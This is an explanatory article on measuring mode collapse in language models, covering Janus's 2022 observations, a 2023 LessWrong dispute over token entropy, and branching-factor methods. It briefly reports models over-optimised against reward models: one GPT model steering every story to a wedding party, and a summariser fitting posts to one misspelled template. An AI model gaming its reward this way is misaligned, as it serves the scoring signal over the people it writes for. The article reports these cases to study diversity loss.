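# Measuring mode collapse in language models: token entropy and the diversity of whole outputs

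## Mode collapse and the dispute over how to measure it

A language model continues text, picking each word partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different continuations. Mode collapse is the loss of that variety, so that samples that should differ repeat the same content. Users of OpenAI's models began applying the term to language models in 2022, and attempts to measure the effect soon followed. An early one, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023, used entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A commenter there doubted this measure because a model's wording could vary freely even if the story was the same every time.

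### Sampling, temperature and training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A story of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand draws, each depending on all the earlier ones.

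The person running the model can reshape the probabilities before each draw by setting a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens, and as $T$ approaches 0 the sampler takes the most likely token every time. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. If the only two candidates have probabilities of 90% and 10%, $T = 2$ turns them into 75% and 25%, and $T = 0.5$ into roughly 99% and 1%.

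Developers build a modern assistant in two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. The base model's samples vary roughly as the training text does, so the same story opening will lead to many different stories. The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the next-token training on examples of good answers. They can also train the model directly on human judgements of which of two outputs is better, which is called preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses these judgements to train a separate reward model, which predicts how well people will like an output. Developers then adjust the language model until its outputs earn high predicted scores.

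### Entropy

For a distribution with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. A fair die has an entropy of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ nats. A die loaded so that six comes up 75% of the time and each other face 5% of the time has an entropy of about 0.96 nats, and a die that always lands on six has none. The exponential of the entropy converts these values into an effective number of equally likely faces: 6 for the fair die, about 2.6 for the loaded one and 1 for the die that always lands on six.

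Entropy depends only on the probabilities in a distribution, not on which outcomes have them, so a die loaded towards one has the same entropy as a die equally loaded towards six. An evaluator can measure a language model's entropy over the next token or over some property of the finished text, such as how a story ends. These are different distributions, and the entropy formula doesn't determine which one matters.

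### What counts as a collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators that often learned to produce only a few of the kinds of picture in their training data. The modes are the peaks of the data's distribution, and a collapsed generator reproduces only some of them. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark used to test 20 leading language models, defines mode collapse as the inability to generate diverse and novel outputs. The essayist Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse* (2022), treats it as a loss of diversity that follows post-training.

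Mode collapse is a loss of diversity relative to some reference, so an evaluator who reports it has to state the reference. A model that names Paris every time someone asks for the capital of France has an entropy near zero on that question, but it has lost nothing, because its developers want consistent answers to factual questions. The natural reference for a die roll is the uniform distribution. The reference for a story might be the base model's continuations of the same opening or a set of stories by human writers. These two references can differ, since a base model's stories can themselves be less varied than those people write.

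The loss of diversity is also easy to miss. Post-training usually improves individual outputs, and Gwern points out that the damage appears only across a whole corpus, so casual use does not reveal it. Benchmarks have missed it too. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* (Gwern, 2024) criticizes existing tests for considering each datapoint in isolation, which means they do not penalize a model for giving a thousand users the same good joke.

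### Janus's observations

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) gave the first detailed description of mode collapse in language models. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher working at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Janus asked both models "Are bugs real?" The base model's answers varied widely, whereas text-davinci-002 at temperature 1 gave very similar answers from sample to sample, typically that there is no one answer to this question. It often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token, and its answers to "Are AIs real?" followed almost exactly the same template.

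Janus inferred that the narrowing generalises beyond the cases that training covered. A stock answer to an odd question might only mean that the model had learned a formula for controversial topics, but Janus doubted this after trying a request much further from ordinary instructions. The request was for a greentext, the clipped first-person story form of the message board 4chan, about the attorney hired on behalf of LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine had claimed was sentient. In sample after sample, the narrator left just as the story was getting started, and the training data probably didn't contain many greentexts with this plot.

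Random numbers gave a cleaner test because the right amount of variety is known. Janus and Ian McKenzie gave the models a prompt in which a speaker agrees to supply a random integer between 0 and 100, and looked at the probability of each number as the next token. The distribution for davinci was fairly uniform, with a slight bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a pronounced peak at 97. With other prompts the peak sometimes moved, usually to 33 or 42, and its height ranged from about 10% to about 70%. An unbiased draw from 101 integers has an entropy of 4.6 nats. A model that puts 70% on one of them has an entropy of at most 2.0 nats, even if it spreads the rest evenly over the other hundred.

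People are also bad at inventing random numbers, so a model that faithfully imitates a human speaker might give lopsided answers too. Janus therefore rewrote the prompt so that the speaker only reported the roll of a fair die. The distribution from text-davinci-002 still looked biased. It became fairly flat, flatter than davinci's, only when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, and much of that improvement disappeared when the same code was placed inside a chat. Number biases of this kind persist. Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists a 2026 item by Jacobs reporting that ChatGPT's picks between 1 and 100 are not uniformly distributed.

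Several people suggested to Janus that all this amounted to a lower effective temperature, which would make it trivial to undo. When Janus raised the temperature to 1.4, little changed. At 1.9 the samples soon became incoherent, but until a nonsense token derailed them they stayed close to the same "no universal answer" formula. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one token has a probability of 99.09%, ten other sensible tokens have 0.09% each, and 50,000 nonsensical ones share the last 0.01%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 leaves the top token at about 91%. At 1.9 it drops to about 39%, while the nonsense tokens rise to about 51% and the ten sensible alternatives together get less than 10%. Post-training has made the sensible alternatives so unlikely that, when the temperature rises enough, the nonsense tokens together become more likely than they are.

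Janus also found that the text tended to return to the same ending after someone edited the middle, and called such endings attractors.

The most vivid case reached Janus secondhand. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, described a GPT model that the team had accidentally over-optimised against a reward model for positive sentiment. Its stories always ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt, though the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. The plot usually got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding party. The account, which Janus introduced as "something like this", includes no samples, counts or probabilities, so it illustrates a possibility but cannot establish how often such a thing happens. OpenAI had published a better-documented example of similar behaviour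 in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, where an over-optimised summariser fitted posts to one template with recurring misspellings.

The original title of Janus's post attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Within days, several credible sources told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Janus added a correction at the top of the post, shortened the title and apologised for spreading the mistake. The observations of the model's behaviour did not depend on how OpenAI had trained it, but they no longer supported the RLHF explanation. The only remaining evidence for that explanation was the summariser and the wedding-party story.

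### The entropy measurements of 2023

By March 2023 OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, and a second post from Conjecture used it to test the supposed link between RLHF and mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* gave collapse a measurable definition, a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy of its output distribution. The final comparison covered three related models: the base model code-davinci-002; text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples; and text-davinci-003. The post had originally used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that it was not the parent of the other two.

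The author used prompts that stop just where a random number should follow and computed the entropy of only the next token. OpenAI's interface did not return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so the plots included bars showing how high the entropy could be if the missing probability were spread evenly over all tokens other than the numbers 0 to 100.

On Janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 did not show the peak at 97. Across four prompts, two from Janus and two new, the author saw no noticeable pattern of the base model having higher entropy than the others. On a further prompt, which asked for a number uniformly at random between 1 and 100, the base model had the lowest entropy. The author called this last result weaker than hoped, because text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer with a number in that range. The author added in the comments that code-davinci-002, unlike davinci, never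 had starkly the lowest entropy.

The absence of a pattern is less surprising because both new prompts imitated a computer session, one in Python and one in a command shell, and Janus had already found text-davinci-002 close to flat in an imitation Python session. The author agreed that fine-tuning did appear to cause text-davinci-002 to collapse on Janus's two prompts. The clearest finding is therefore only that the RLHF model lacked a peak that the fine-tuned model had.

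The greentext also came out differently. The author cut Janus's prompt before anyone mentioned leaving and drew ten completions from the base model davinci at temperature 0.3. The narrator left in six of them, three repeated endlessly, and one did neither. If a base model also produces stories in which the narrator leaves, that ending is weak evidence of damage from post-training. But a temperature of 0.3 narrows any model's output, so these ten samples cannot show how varied davinci's stories are at temperature 1.

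For the RLHF model's lack of collapse the author had an explanation ready. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution $q$ has moved from the distribution $p$ of the model it started from:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

For example, the divergence of the loaded die above from a fair one is 0.83 nats. If the penalty keeps the divergence small, the entropy can't change much either, and the author sketched a proof that the change in entropy shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The argument is sound, but the author warned that the constants in the bound might be too large for it to matter in practice. The bound also doesn't constrain the entropy of a model that training has moved far from its starting point, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning generally has no penalty on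 divergence.

The post's author had other reservations, describing the conclusion as confident but not certain and acknowledging that they had not tried every possible prompt. The author also accepted two pieces of evidence on the other side. First, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which appeared just after the post was written, showed that RLHF had worsened the model's calibration, with lower-entropy probabilities on its answers to test questions. Second, the author took over-optimised models to have lower entropy. The post claimed only that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than LessWrong readers generally believed, and that the author knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning does.

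### The objection

The first long comment under the March 2023 post noted that people who had generated more than a few poems with ChatGPT or text-davinci-003 kept remarking on how alike the poems were. The commenter had just spent hours on Japanese waka verse, in which text-davinci-002 readily varied its topics and forms while text-davinci-003 produced only unusable greeting-card sentiment. If the entropy plots showed no collapse in text-davinci-003, the commenter argued, the author's way of measuring it might be wrong.

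The commenter suggested that next-token entropy measures uncertainty only one step ahead, whereas most of the effect of reinforcement learning would show in the long run. A set of samples could therefore be highly repetitive without any fall in the entropy at each step. The commenter compared this to a chess grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent. The grandmaster often has several equally good moves, so an observer would often fail to predict the next one but could predict the result with near certainty, because all the moves lead to a win.

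By the commenter's reasoning, the over-optimised model in Christiano's story may have had plenty of freedom at each token, with events before the wedding free to vary. Its token entropy might then match or exceed an ordinary model's, and a graph of token entropies would not distinguish it. Yet if "every story ends in a wedding party", entropy of some kind had clearly fallen. The commenter raised this as a possibility and offered no measurement. The post's author had assumed the opposite, that over-optimised models have low entropy, but had no figures for this model either.

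The random-number prompts could not settle whether token entropy measures the diversity of whole outputs. When the whole answer is a single token, the distribution over tokens is also the distribution over outputs, so one cannot vary without the other. A story takes thousands of token draws, and a model can vary the wording while still reaching similar endings. The entropies in the 2023 post are valid measurements of collapse in random numbers, but they provide almost no information about collapse in stories or poems.

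The commenter proposed two remedies, measuring entropy over longer sequences instead of single tokens and comparing whole samples by their embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a trained encoder assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Poems that share no phrasing but are all cheerful in the same way would appear varied if measured by token counts, but their embeddings should still be close together. The commenter suggested that anyone could send samples from different models to OpenAI's embedding service and see how they cluster.

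The post's author reported having already tried this, encoding the completions with OpenAI's embedding model in the hope that the Euclidean distances between them would be informative. Completions that looked similar came out far apart, and the author gave up. In the same reply, the author agreed that the phenomenon is hard to measure and denied having meant that Janus's results were wrong. The reply includes no examples or distances, not even for unrelated texts, so it is hard to tell what counts as a large distance. A single abandoned attempt with one encoder is only a reason for caution about the method.

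The author and the commenter also disagreed about whether RLHF needs special measures to prevent collapse. The author cited Anthropic researchers, who had mentioned in passing that the KL penalty might be irrelevant. The commenter recalled that OpenAI had kept training its model on the original text during RLHF, which would act much like a KL penalty. Outsiders were unlikely to settle this by experiment, because OpenAI was by then withdrawing access to code-davinci-002, the base model in the comparison.

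Later in the thread, the commenter ranked davinci's samples as the most diverse, followed by text-davinci-002's and then text-davinci-003's. This was an impression from use, and the commenter had too little experience with code-davinci-002 to rank it. On Janus's number prompt, however, text-davinci-002 is more collapsed than text-davinci-003. Both orderings could be correct, the commenter's for poems and Janus's for numbers, but nobody in the thread had measured both token entropy and variety of content on the same samples.

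## How to measure per-token entropy

The random-number tests of 2023 needed the entropy of only one token per prompt. For a longer output such as a story, an evaluator has to combine the entropies at many positions into one number. The standard approach is to average them along outputs the model itself generated. The exponential of this average is the branching factor, which researchers interpret as the effective number of next tokens at each step.

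### The procedure

1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the sampling settings, such as a temperature of 1.
2. Draw several outputs for each prompt from the model under test.
3. At every position in every output, take the model's probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the output so far, and compute their entropy.
4. Add up the entropies along each output and divide by its number of tokens.
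5. Average over the outputs for each prompt, then over the prompts.

The outputs have to come from the model itself because the entropy at each position depends on the text before it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) supplied a base model and its post-trained version with an opening on a specific topic, placed after either a prompt that asked for that topic or a vaguer prompt that the opening didn't quite match. It then averaged the entropy over tokens 6 to 300. The mismatch raised the post-trained model's entropy in every domain and lowered the base model's. Supplying the same opening to both models can therefore push their entropies in opposite directions.

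### The chain rule and the branching factor

The sum in step 4 has a precise meaning. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the probability of the output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over outputs gives the chain rule:

$$H(Y_{1:N} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[H(Y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

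The left side is the sequence entropy, the entropy of the distribution over whole outputs. The right side is the expected sum of the token entropies along an output. Nobody can compute the left side directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different thousand-token outputs, but a modest number of sampled outputs is enough to estimate the right side.

Suppose a model writes only two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability one half. After A, four tokens are equally likely, and after B, only one is possible. The first token has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The second has an entropy of 1.39 nats after A and zero after B, for an average of 0.69. The sequence entropy is the sum of the two, 1.39 nats. Computing the entropy of the five possible outputs directly gives the same answer.

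The branching factor is

$$B = e^{H/N}$$

where $H$ is the sequence entropy and $N$ the number of tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, explain it with a tree that splits into $B$ equal branches at each of $N$ steps and so has $B^N$ ends. Setting $B^N$ equal to $e^H$, the effective number of outputs, gives the formula. In the two-token example $B$ is 2. As Yang and colleagues point out, trees of different shapes can share a branching factor. A model that chose between two tokens at both steps would also have a $B$ of 2, and so would one that chose among four at the start and then had no choice at all.

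Real outputs vary in length. If the evaluator counts the end-of-text marker as a token, the summed entropy also includes the model's uncertainty about when to stop, and the sum can rise simply because outputs get longer.

### Exact entropies or sampled log-probabilities

Calculating the exact entropy at a position requires a sum over the whole vocabulary. The negative log-probability of the sampled token is an estimate that takes less computation. For example, if there are two candidate tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the exact entropy is 0.33 nats. The estimate is 0.11 nats 90% of the time and 2.30 nats the other 10%, so it averages 0.33 nats.

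The substitute is therefore noisy at a single position, but the noise averages out over a long output. The expected error at the next position is zero whatever the preceding text, so errors at different positions are uncorrelated and the variance of their average over $N$ tokens shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Yang and colleagues confirmed this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the noise became low enough for practical use within about 20 tokens. They computed exact entropies for short outputs and used log-probabilities for long ones to save memory, and they recommend switching between 20 and 50 tokens. The averaged substitute converges only to the average entropy along that particular output, so the evaluator still needs several outputs per prompt.

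They also warn that averaging log-probabilities over a few samples underestimates the entropy, because the samples miss the long tail of unlikely outputs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, their entropy estimate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64.

This can't be a bias in the average, because the expected value of $-\ln p$ over samples from $p$ is the entropy, however few samples there are. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) proved the matching result for KL divergence in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Averaging sampled log-probability ratios gives an unbiased estimate with high variance. Replacing each sampled term with an exact sum over the vocabulary keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases the variance.

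An estimate from a small sample can still be too low more often than not. If rare outputs contribute much of the entropy, most small samples miss them and give low estimates, while the occasional sample that includes one gives an estimate that is far too high. This skew might explain the rise. Either way, the practical advice is to use exact entropies where possible and to add samples until the estimate settles. Yang and colleagues treat their absolute values as lower bounds and put more trust in ratios between models. With exact entropies, very few samples can be enough. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), which estimates entropy over a limited number of upcoming tokens, reports very low variance with two to four sampled continuations.

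### Truncation

Samplers often discard unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The evaluator should compute entropies from these rescaled probabilities, because the chain rule holds only if the outputs and the entropies come from the same distribution.

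Truncating the distribution can greatly change the measured entropy. Suppose one token has a probability of 92% and 800 others have 0.01% each. The full entropy is 0.81 nats. Keeping only the top 100 tokens reduces it to 0.11 nats, and top-p sampling at 0.9 reduces it to zero because only one token remains. The same happens at any position where the model gives one token a probability above 90%, which is common after post-training.

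Yang and colleagues used top-p at 0.9 with a temperature of 1, partly to keep the base models' text coherent. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) kept the 100 most likely tokens instead, and their findings held when they estimated entropy from the top 5,000.

### Averaging per token or per output

When outputs differ in length, the evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose one output has 10 tokens at 2 nats each and another has 90 tokens at 1 nat each. Averaging within each output first, then across the two, gives 1.5 nats, or a branching factor of 4.5. Pooling all 100 tokens gives the long output nine times the weight of the short one, so the average falls to 1.1 nats and the branching factor to 3.0.

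On maths problems, Cheng and colleagues found that post-training reduced the branching factor of Llama-3.1-8B by 72% (from 5.31 to 1.51) when they averaged per output, but by only 51% (from 3.57 to 1.76) when they pooled. They recommend pooling for structured tasks such as maths and code, and averaging per output for open-ended ones such as stories.

Papers also differ in how they average over prompts. Yang and colleagues compute a branching factor for each prompt and average the results, whereas Cheng and colleagues average the entropies and then take the exponential. For two prompts with branching factors of 1 and 4, the first method gives 2.5 and the second gives 2.

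### Perplexity on a reference text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text, usually one that people wrote. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text's tokens. The same formula applied to tokens sampled from the model gives the branching factor, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens as it generates text.

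Token entropy and perplexity can move in opposite directions. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared each model's entropy over its own outputs with its log loss on human text (the logarithm of perplexity). Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the log loss. An evaluator who used perplexity to measure variety would therefore conclude that these models became more varied, even though their token entropy fell.

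Cheng and colleagues add to the confusion by calling their pooled figure "generation perplexity", although it too describes the model's own outputs.

### Hosted models and different tokenizers

All of this assumes access to the model's probabilities. Companies that run models on their own servers may return only the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, as OpenAI did for the models in the 2023 tests. The evaluator can then only bound the entropy. Suppose the service returns five tokens with probabilities of 90%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 1%, leaving 2% for the other tokens. The entropy is lowest if two of those have 1% each and highest if the 2% is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bounds are 0.49 and 0.70 nats. If the other tokens had 30% instead, they alone could contribute up to 3.8 nats, and the upper bound would be of little use.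 If the service also returns the log-probability of every token it draws, the evaluator can average those instead.

Branching factors are also hard to compare between model families, because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and the branching factor depends on how long those tokens are. For a fixed distribution over texts, the definition implies that longer tokens give a larger branching factor, because the sequence entropy $H$ stays the same while the number of tokens $N$ falls, so $H/N$ rises. For example, a sequence entropy of 100 nats gives a branching factor $B$ of 2.7 over 100 tokens and 7.4 over 50. Yang and colleagues, however, write that longer tokens tend to produce a smaller branching factor.

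Their remedy is to compare models within a family, or to compare families by the ratio of the base model's branching factor to the post-trained model's. Both models in each pair share a tokenizer, so the direction of the change is reliable. The size of the ratio still depends on token length, since halving the number of tokens in both models' outputs would square the ratio. Dividing the sequence entropy by the number of characters instead of tokens would avoid this dependence.

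### How far post-training lowers the branching factor

Yang and colleagues (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) drew 50 outputs per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories based on 11 human-written plots, writing without words from a banned list, and continuing strings of random tokens. They later added models from the OLMo-2 and Qwen families.

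The base models' branching factors were typically 2 to 5 times those of the post-trained models. At some opening positions the difference was tenfold, at 12 against 1.2 (about 2.5 nats against 0.2). The gap was largest on random strings and smallest for OLMo-2. Among the Llama models, post-training made far more difference than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. Adding information to the prompt didn't always narrow the output. On the banned-words task, a longer list of banned words raised the branching factor.

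These models are now old, with Llama-2 dating from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024. Cheng and colleagues provide figures from May 2026 for three somewhat more recent families. For each task, they used 100 prompts and drew 100 outputs of up to 4,000 tokens per prompt. The table gives the branching factor before and after post-training, averaged per output.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
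|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Coding | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

The branching factor fell in all twelve comparisons, and in eight of them it fell by a factor of 2 to 5. The most notable exception was Qwen3-8B on maths, where the base model's branching factor was already nearly as low as the post-trained model's. This shows that base models don't always provide a diverse baseline for comparison.

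Some of the difference on stories may also come from the kind of text each model wrote. Cheng and colleagues noticed that base models often treated a story prompt as a short passage to continue instead of writing the requested story. Their figures cover only open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the newest from 2025, so they can't be used as estimates for the leading assistants of late 2026.

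### Which stage of training is responsible

OLMo-2's developers released checkpoints from between the stages of post-training, so Yang and colleagues could measure the effect of each stage separately on the story task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.

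A separate set of public checkpoints, from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, allowed a comparison of DPO with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. Fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and applying either DPO or PPO to the fine-tuned model reduced it further, to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs caused a smaller further reduction.

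The token entropy results fit the March 2023 post's doubts about singling out RLHF. In two of the three pipelines, fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in entropy. But three pipelines and one task with 11 plots are too few to rank the methods in general.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards narrow paths already in the base model. To test this, they generated text with the base model Llama-3-70B and had the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a single word whenever the base model's next-token prediction was uncertain. Most of these interventions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. This fits the hypothesis, but some reduction was likely anyway because the method intervenes where the base model is most uncertain.

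### How entropy changes along the output

A single average also hides how entropy changes with position. Yang and colleagues computed the branching factor over every five tokens and found that it usually declined as the output grew, in both base and post-trained models. It declined even on random strings, where no plot or argument makes the next token more predictable.

To find out why, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped at the substitution and then generally fell again, in both base and post-trained models. They concluded that the decline comes from a model conditioning on its own growing text, while post-training sets the level and makes the early drop steeper. One post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, stayed between roughly 1.1 and 1.4 throughout, a range so low that noise can distort the curve.

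The experiment shows that post-training isn't needed for the decline. It is weaker evidence about whether it matters who wrote the text, because the random tokens were also less coherent than the model's own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the mismatched opening was coherent, and the base model's entropy went down.

The direction of the trend may also depend on truncation. Cao and colleagues measured base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, without discarding unlikely tokens. In 5,000 outputs per setting, the entropy per step rose with length, while the log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported a similar rise for GPT-2 and an older recurrent network. Cao and colleagues favour the explanation that the model occasionally draws a rare token, which creates an unfamiliar context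 and makes further errors more likely. Top-p sampling removes most of those rare tokens, which may be why the curves of Yang and colleagues fall, although the prompts also differed.

An evaluator who compares two models' per-token entropy should compare it at matching positions as well as overall. Only the longer outputs reach late positions, so a change in entropy there can also reflect which outputs are left.

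### What the branching factor predicts

The branching factor is the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at a typical step. A model would have a branching factor of 1.2 if it faced an even choice between two tokens about once every four tokens and no choice in between. This leaves very little freedom at each step, but over a thousand tokens it gives $1.2^{1000}$, or about $10^{79}$, effective outputs.

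It also gives some idea of how much the sampling settings can affect the output, because temperature and truncation have little probability to redistribute when one token holds nearly all of it. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 science and maths questions from MMLU, moving from a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 to a temperature of 1 with no truncation. The accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while that of its post-trained version fell from 78.5% to 75.9%. The contrast was weaker in a smaller pair, where Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54.0% to 37.0% and its post-trained version from 63.0% to 50.5%. The smaller post-trained model's relative loss was 20%, twice the limit that the study gives as typical of post-trained models.

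The same caution applies to their claim that the branching factor strongly predicts how much accuracy varies from sample to sample. Among models of similar size, accuracy did vary less for those with lower branching factors. But two models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, had the same branching factor of 1.23. With a single answer per question, the standard deviation of accuracy was 27.1 points for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger.

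## Why every story can end the same way while token entropy stays high

A branching factor counts every choice a model makes, whether between two synonyms or between two endings. The commenter objected in 2023 that having many choices of wording could hide the loss of the choices readers care about. We can make this objection precise by splitting the sequence entropy into a part for the ending and a part for everything else. In a 500-token story, losing every ending but one can lower the average token entropy by less than 1%.

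### Splitting the entropy by outcome

Let $Y$ be the whole output and $S = f(Y)$ its outcome, such as how the story ends. Here $f$ is a fixed rule that assigns one outcome to every possible text. The chain rule expands the entropy of the pair in two ways:

$$H(Y, S) = H(Y) + H(S \mid Y) = H(S) + H(Y \mid S)$$

Anyone who has the text can work out its outcome, so $H(S \mid Y)$ is zero and

$$H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y \mid S)$$

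Sequence entropy is outcome entropy plus the average entropy of the texts that share an outcome. This within-outcome entropy, $H(Y \mid S)$, measures variation in the wording and every other detail the rule ignores, such as character names or scene order. It can be hundreds of nats even when the outcome entropy is zero.

The evaluator decides what counts as an outcome, and this determines how the total entropy splits into outcome entropy and within-outcome entropy. Recording each story's ending, setting and protagonist gives a higher outcome entropy than recording only the ending, and lowers the within-outcome entropy by the same amount.

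In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) apply the same identity to models trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. They split the outputs by whether the final answer is correct, then split the valid solutions by strategy. A model may keep all its strategies but write each one up in only one way. Yu and colleagues call this "realization-level standardization" and reserve the term mode collapse for a loss of strategies. Both changes lower the entropy of the whole output, so they can't be distinguished by that entropy alone.

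The identity also requires that the same text always get the same label. If a judge sometimes gives one text different labels, $H(S \mid Y)$ is above zero, and the evaluator has to subtract it from the right-hand side to avoid counting inconsistent labelling as variety in the stories.

Sorting the stories by ending and averaging the token entropies within each group doesn't isolate the within-outcome entropy. In a story that ends in a wedding, the entropy of the early tokens still includes the model's uncertainty about whether there will be a wedding. Yu and colleagues show, for correct and incorrect answers, that the group averages, weighted by group size, add up to the overall average.

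### Twenty endings in 500 tokens

Suppose a model writes 500-token stories with an average token entropy of 1 nat, so the sequence entropy is 500 nats. If the stories have twenty equally likely endings, the outcome entropy is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, and the other 497 nats are within-outcome entropy.

Now suppose that training removes nineteen of the endings but leaves the wording as varied as before. The sequence entropy drops to 497 nats. The average token entropy drops from 1.000 to 0.994 nats, and the branching factor drops from 2.72 to 2.70.

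An evaluator would need a very large sample to notice the collapse from token entropy. If a story's average token entropy has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across stories, it takes about 2,200 stories from each model before the difference between the models' averages is twice its standard error. Someone reading the endings would notice much sooner, because if twenty endings were equally likely, three stories would all end the same way only once in 400 tries.

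The dilution is weaker in short outputs. If an output has only ten tokens at 1 nat each, reducing twenty outcomes to one lowers the average to 0.70 nats and the branching factor to 2.01. In general, $k$ outcomes can contribute at most $(\ln k)/N$ nats per token to an output of $N$ tokens. Because the logarithm grows slowly, even a million equally likely plots would account for only 13.8 of the 500 nats in the earlier example.

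For the same reason, subtracting one large entropy from another is a poor way to estimate the outcome entropy. A 1% error in the sequence entropy is 5 nats, which is more than the entire entropy of the twenty endings. The evaluator has to identify the outcomes and measure how they vary.

### Rare turns in the plot

The decomposition doesn't show which tokens determine the outcome. The outcome might depend on a single word near the end, or on a small risk that recurs throughout the story. The 2023 commenter expected much of the effect of reinforcement learning to lie in whether a model uses certain rare tokens.

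Suppose that at every step the model has a probability of 0.001 of writing a token that starts a wedding scene. This possibility adds very little to the entropy of the step:

$$-0.001 \ln 0.001 - 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.008 \text{ nats}$$

If each step has a 0.1% chance of introducing a wedding, the chance of at least one wedding in 500 steps is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. If training removed that possibility, about two in five stories would lose their weddings, but the entropy of each step would change by only 0.008 nats.

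Training could also make the turn to a wedding more likely. At a probability of 0.01 per step, 99.3% of the stories contain a wedding, and the entropy of the outcome (wedding or no wedding) falls from 0.67 nats to 0.04. But each step before the wedding now contributes 0.056 nats of token entropy instead of 0.008. Even if a story can turn to a wedding only once, so that later steps contribute nothing, the average contribution over all 500 tokens rises from about 0.006 nats to 0.011. Token entropy rises even though nearly every story now contains a wedding, because the timing of the wedding still varies. The over-optimised model in Christiano's anecdote could have worked this way.

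### A thousand plots with almost no token entropy

Token entropy can also be low when whole outputs are diverse. For example, a model might pick one of 1,000 equally likely plots with its first token and then write a fixed text of 499 tokens for that plot. The first token has an entropy of 6.9 nats and the other 499 have none, so the average is 0.014 nats per token, which gives a branching factor of 1.014.

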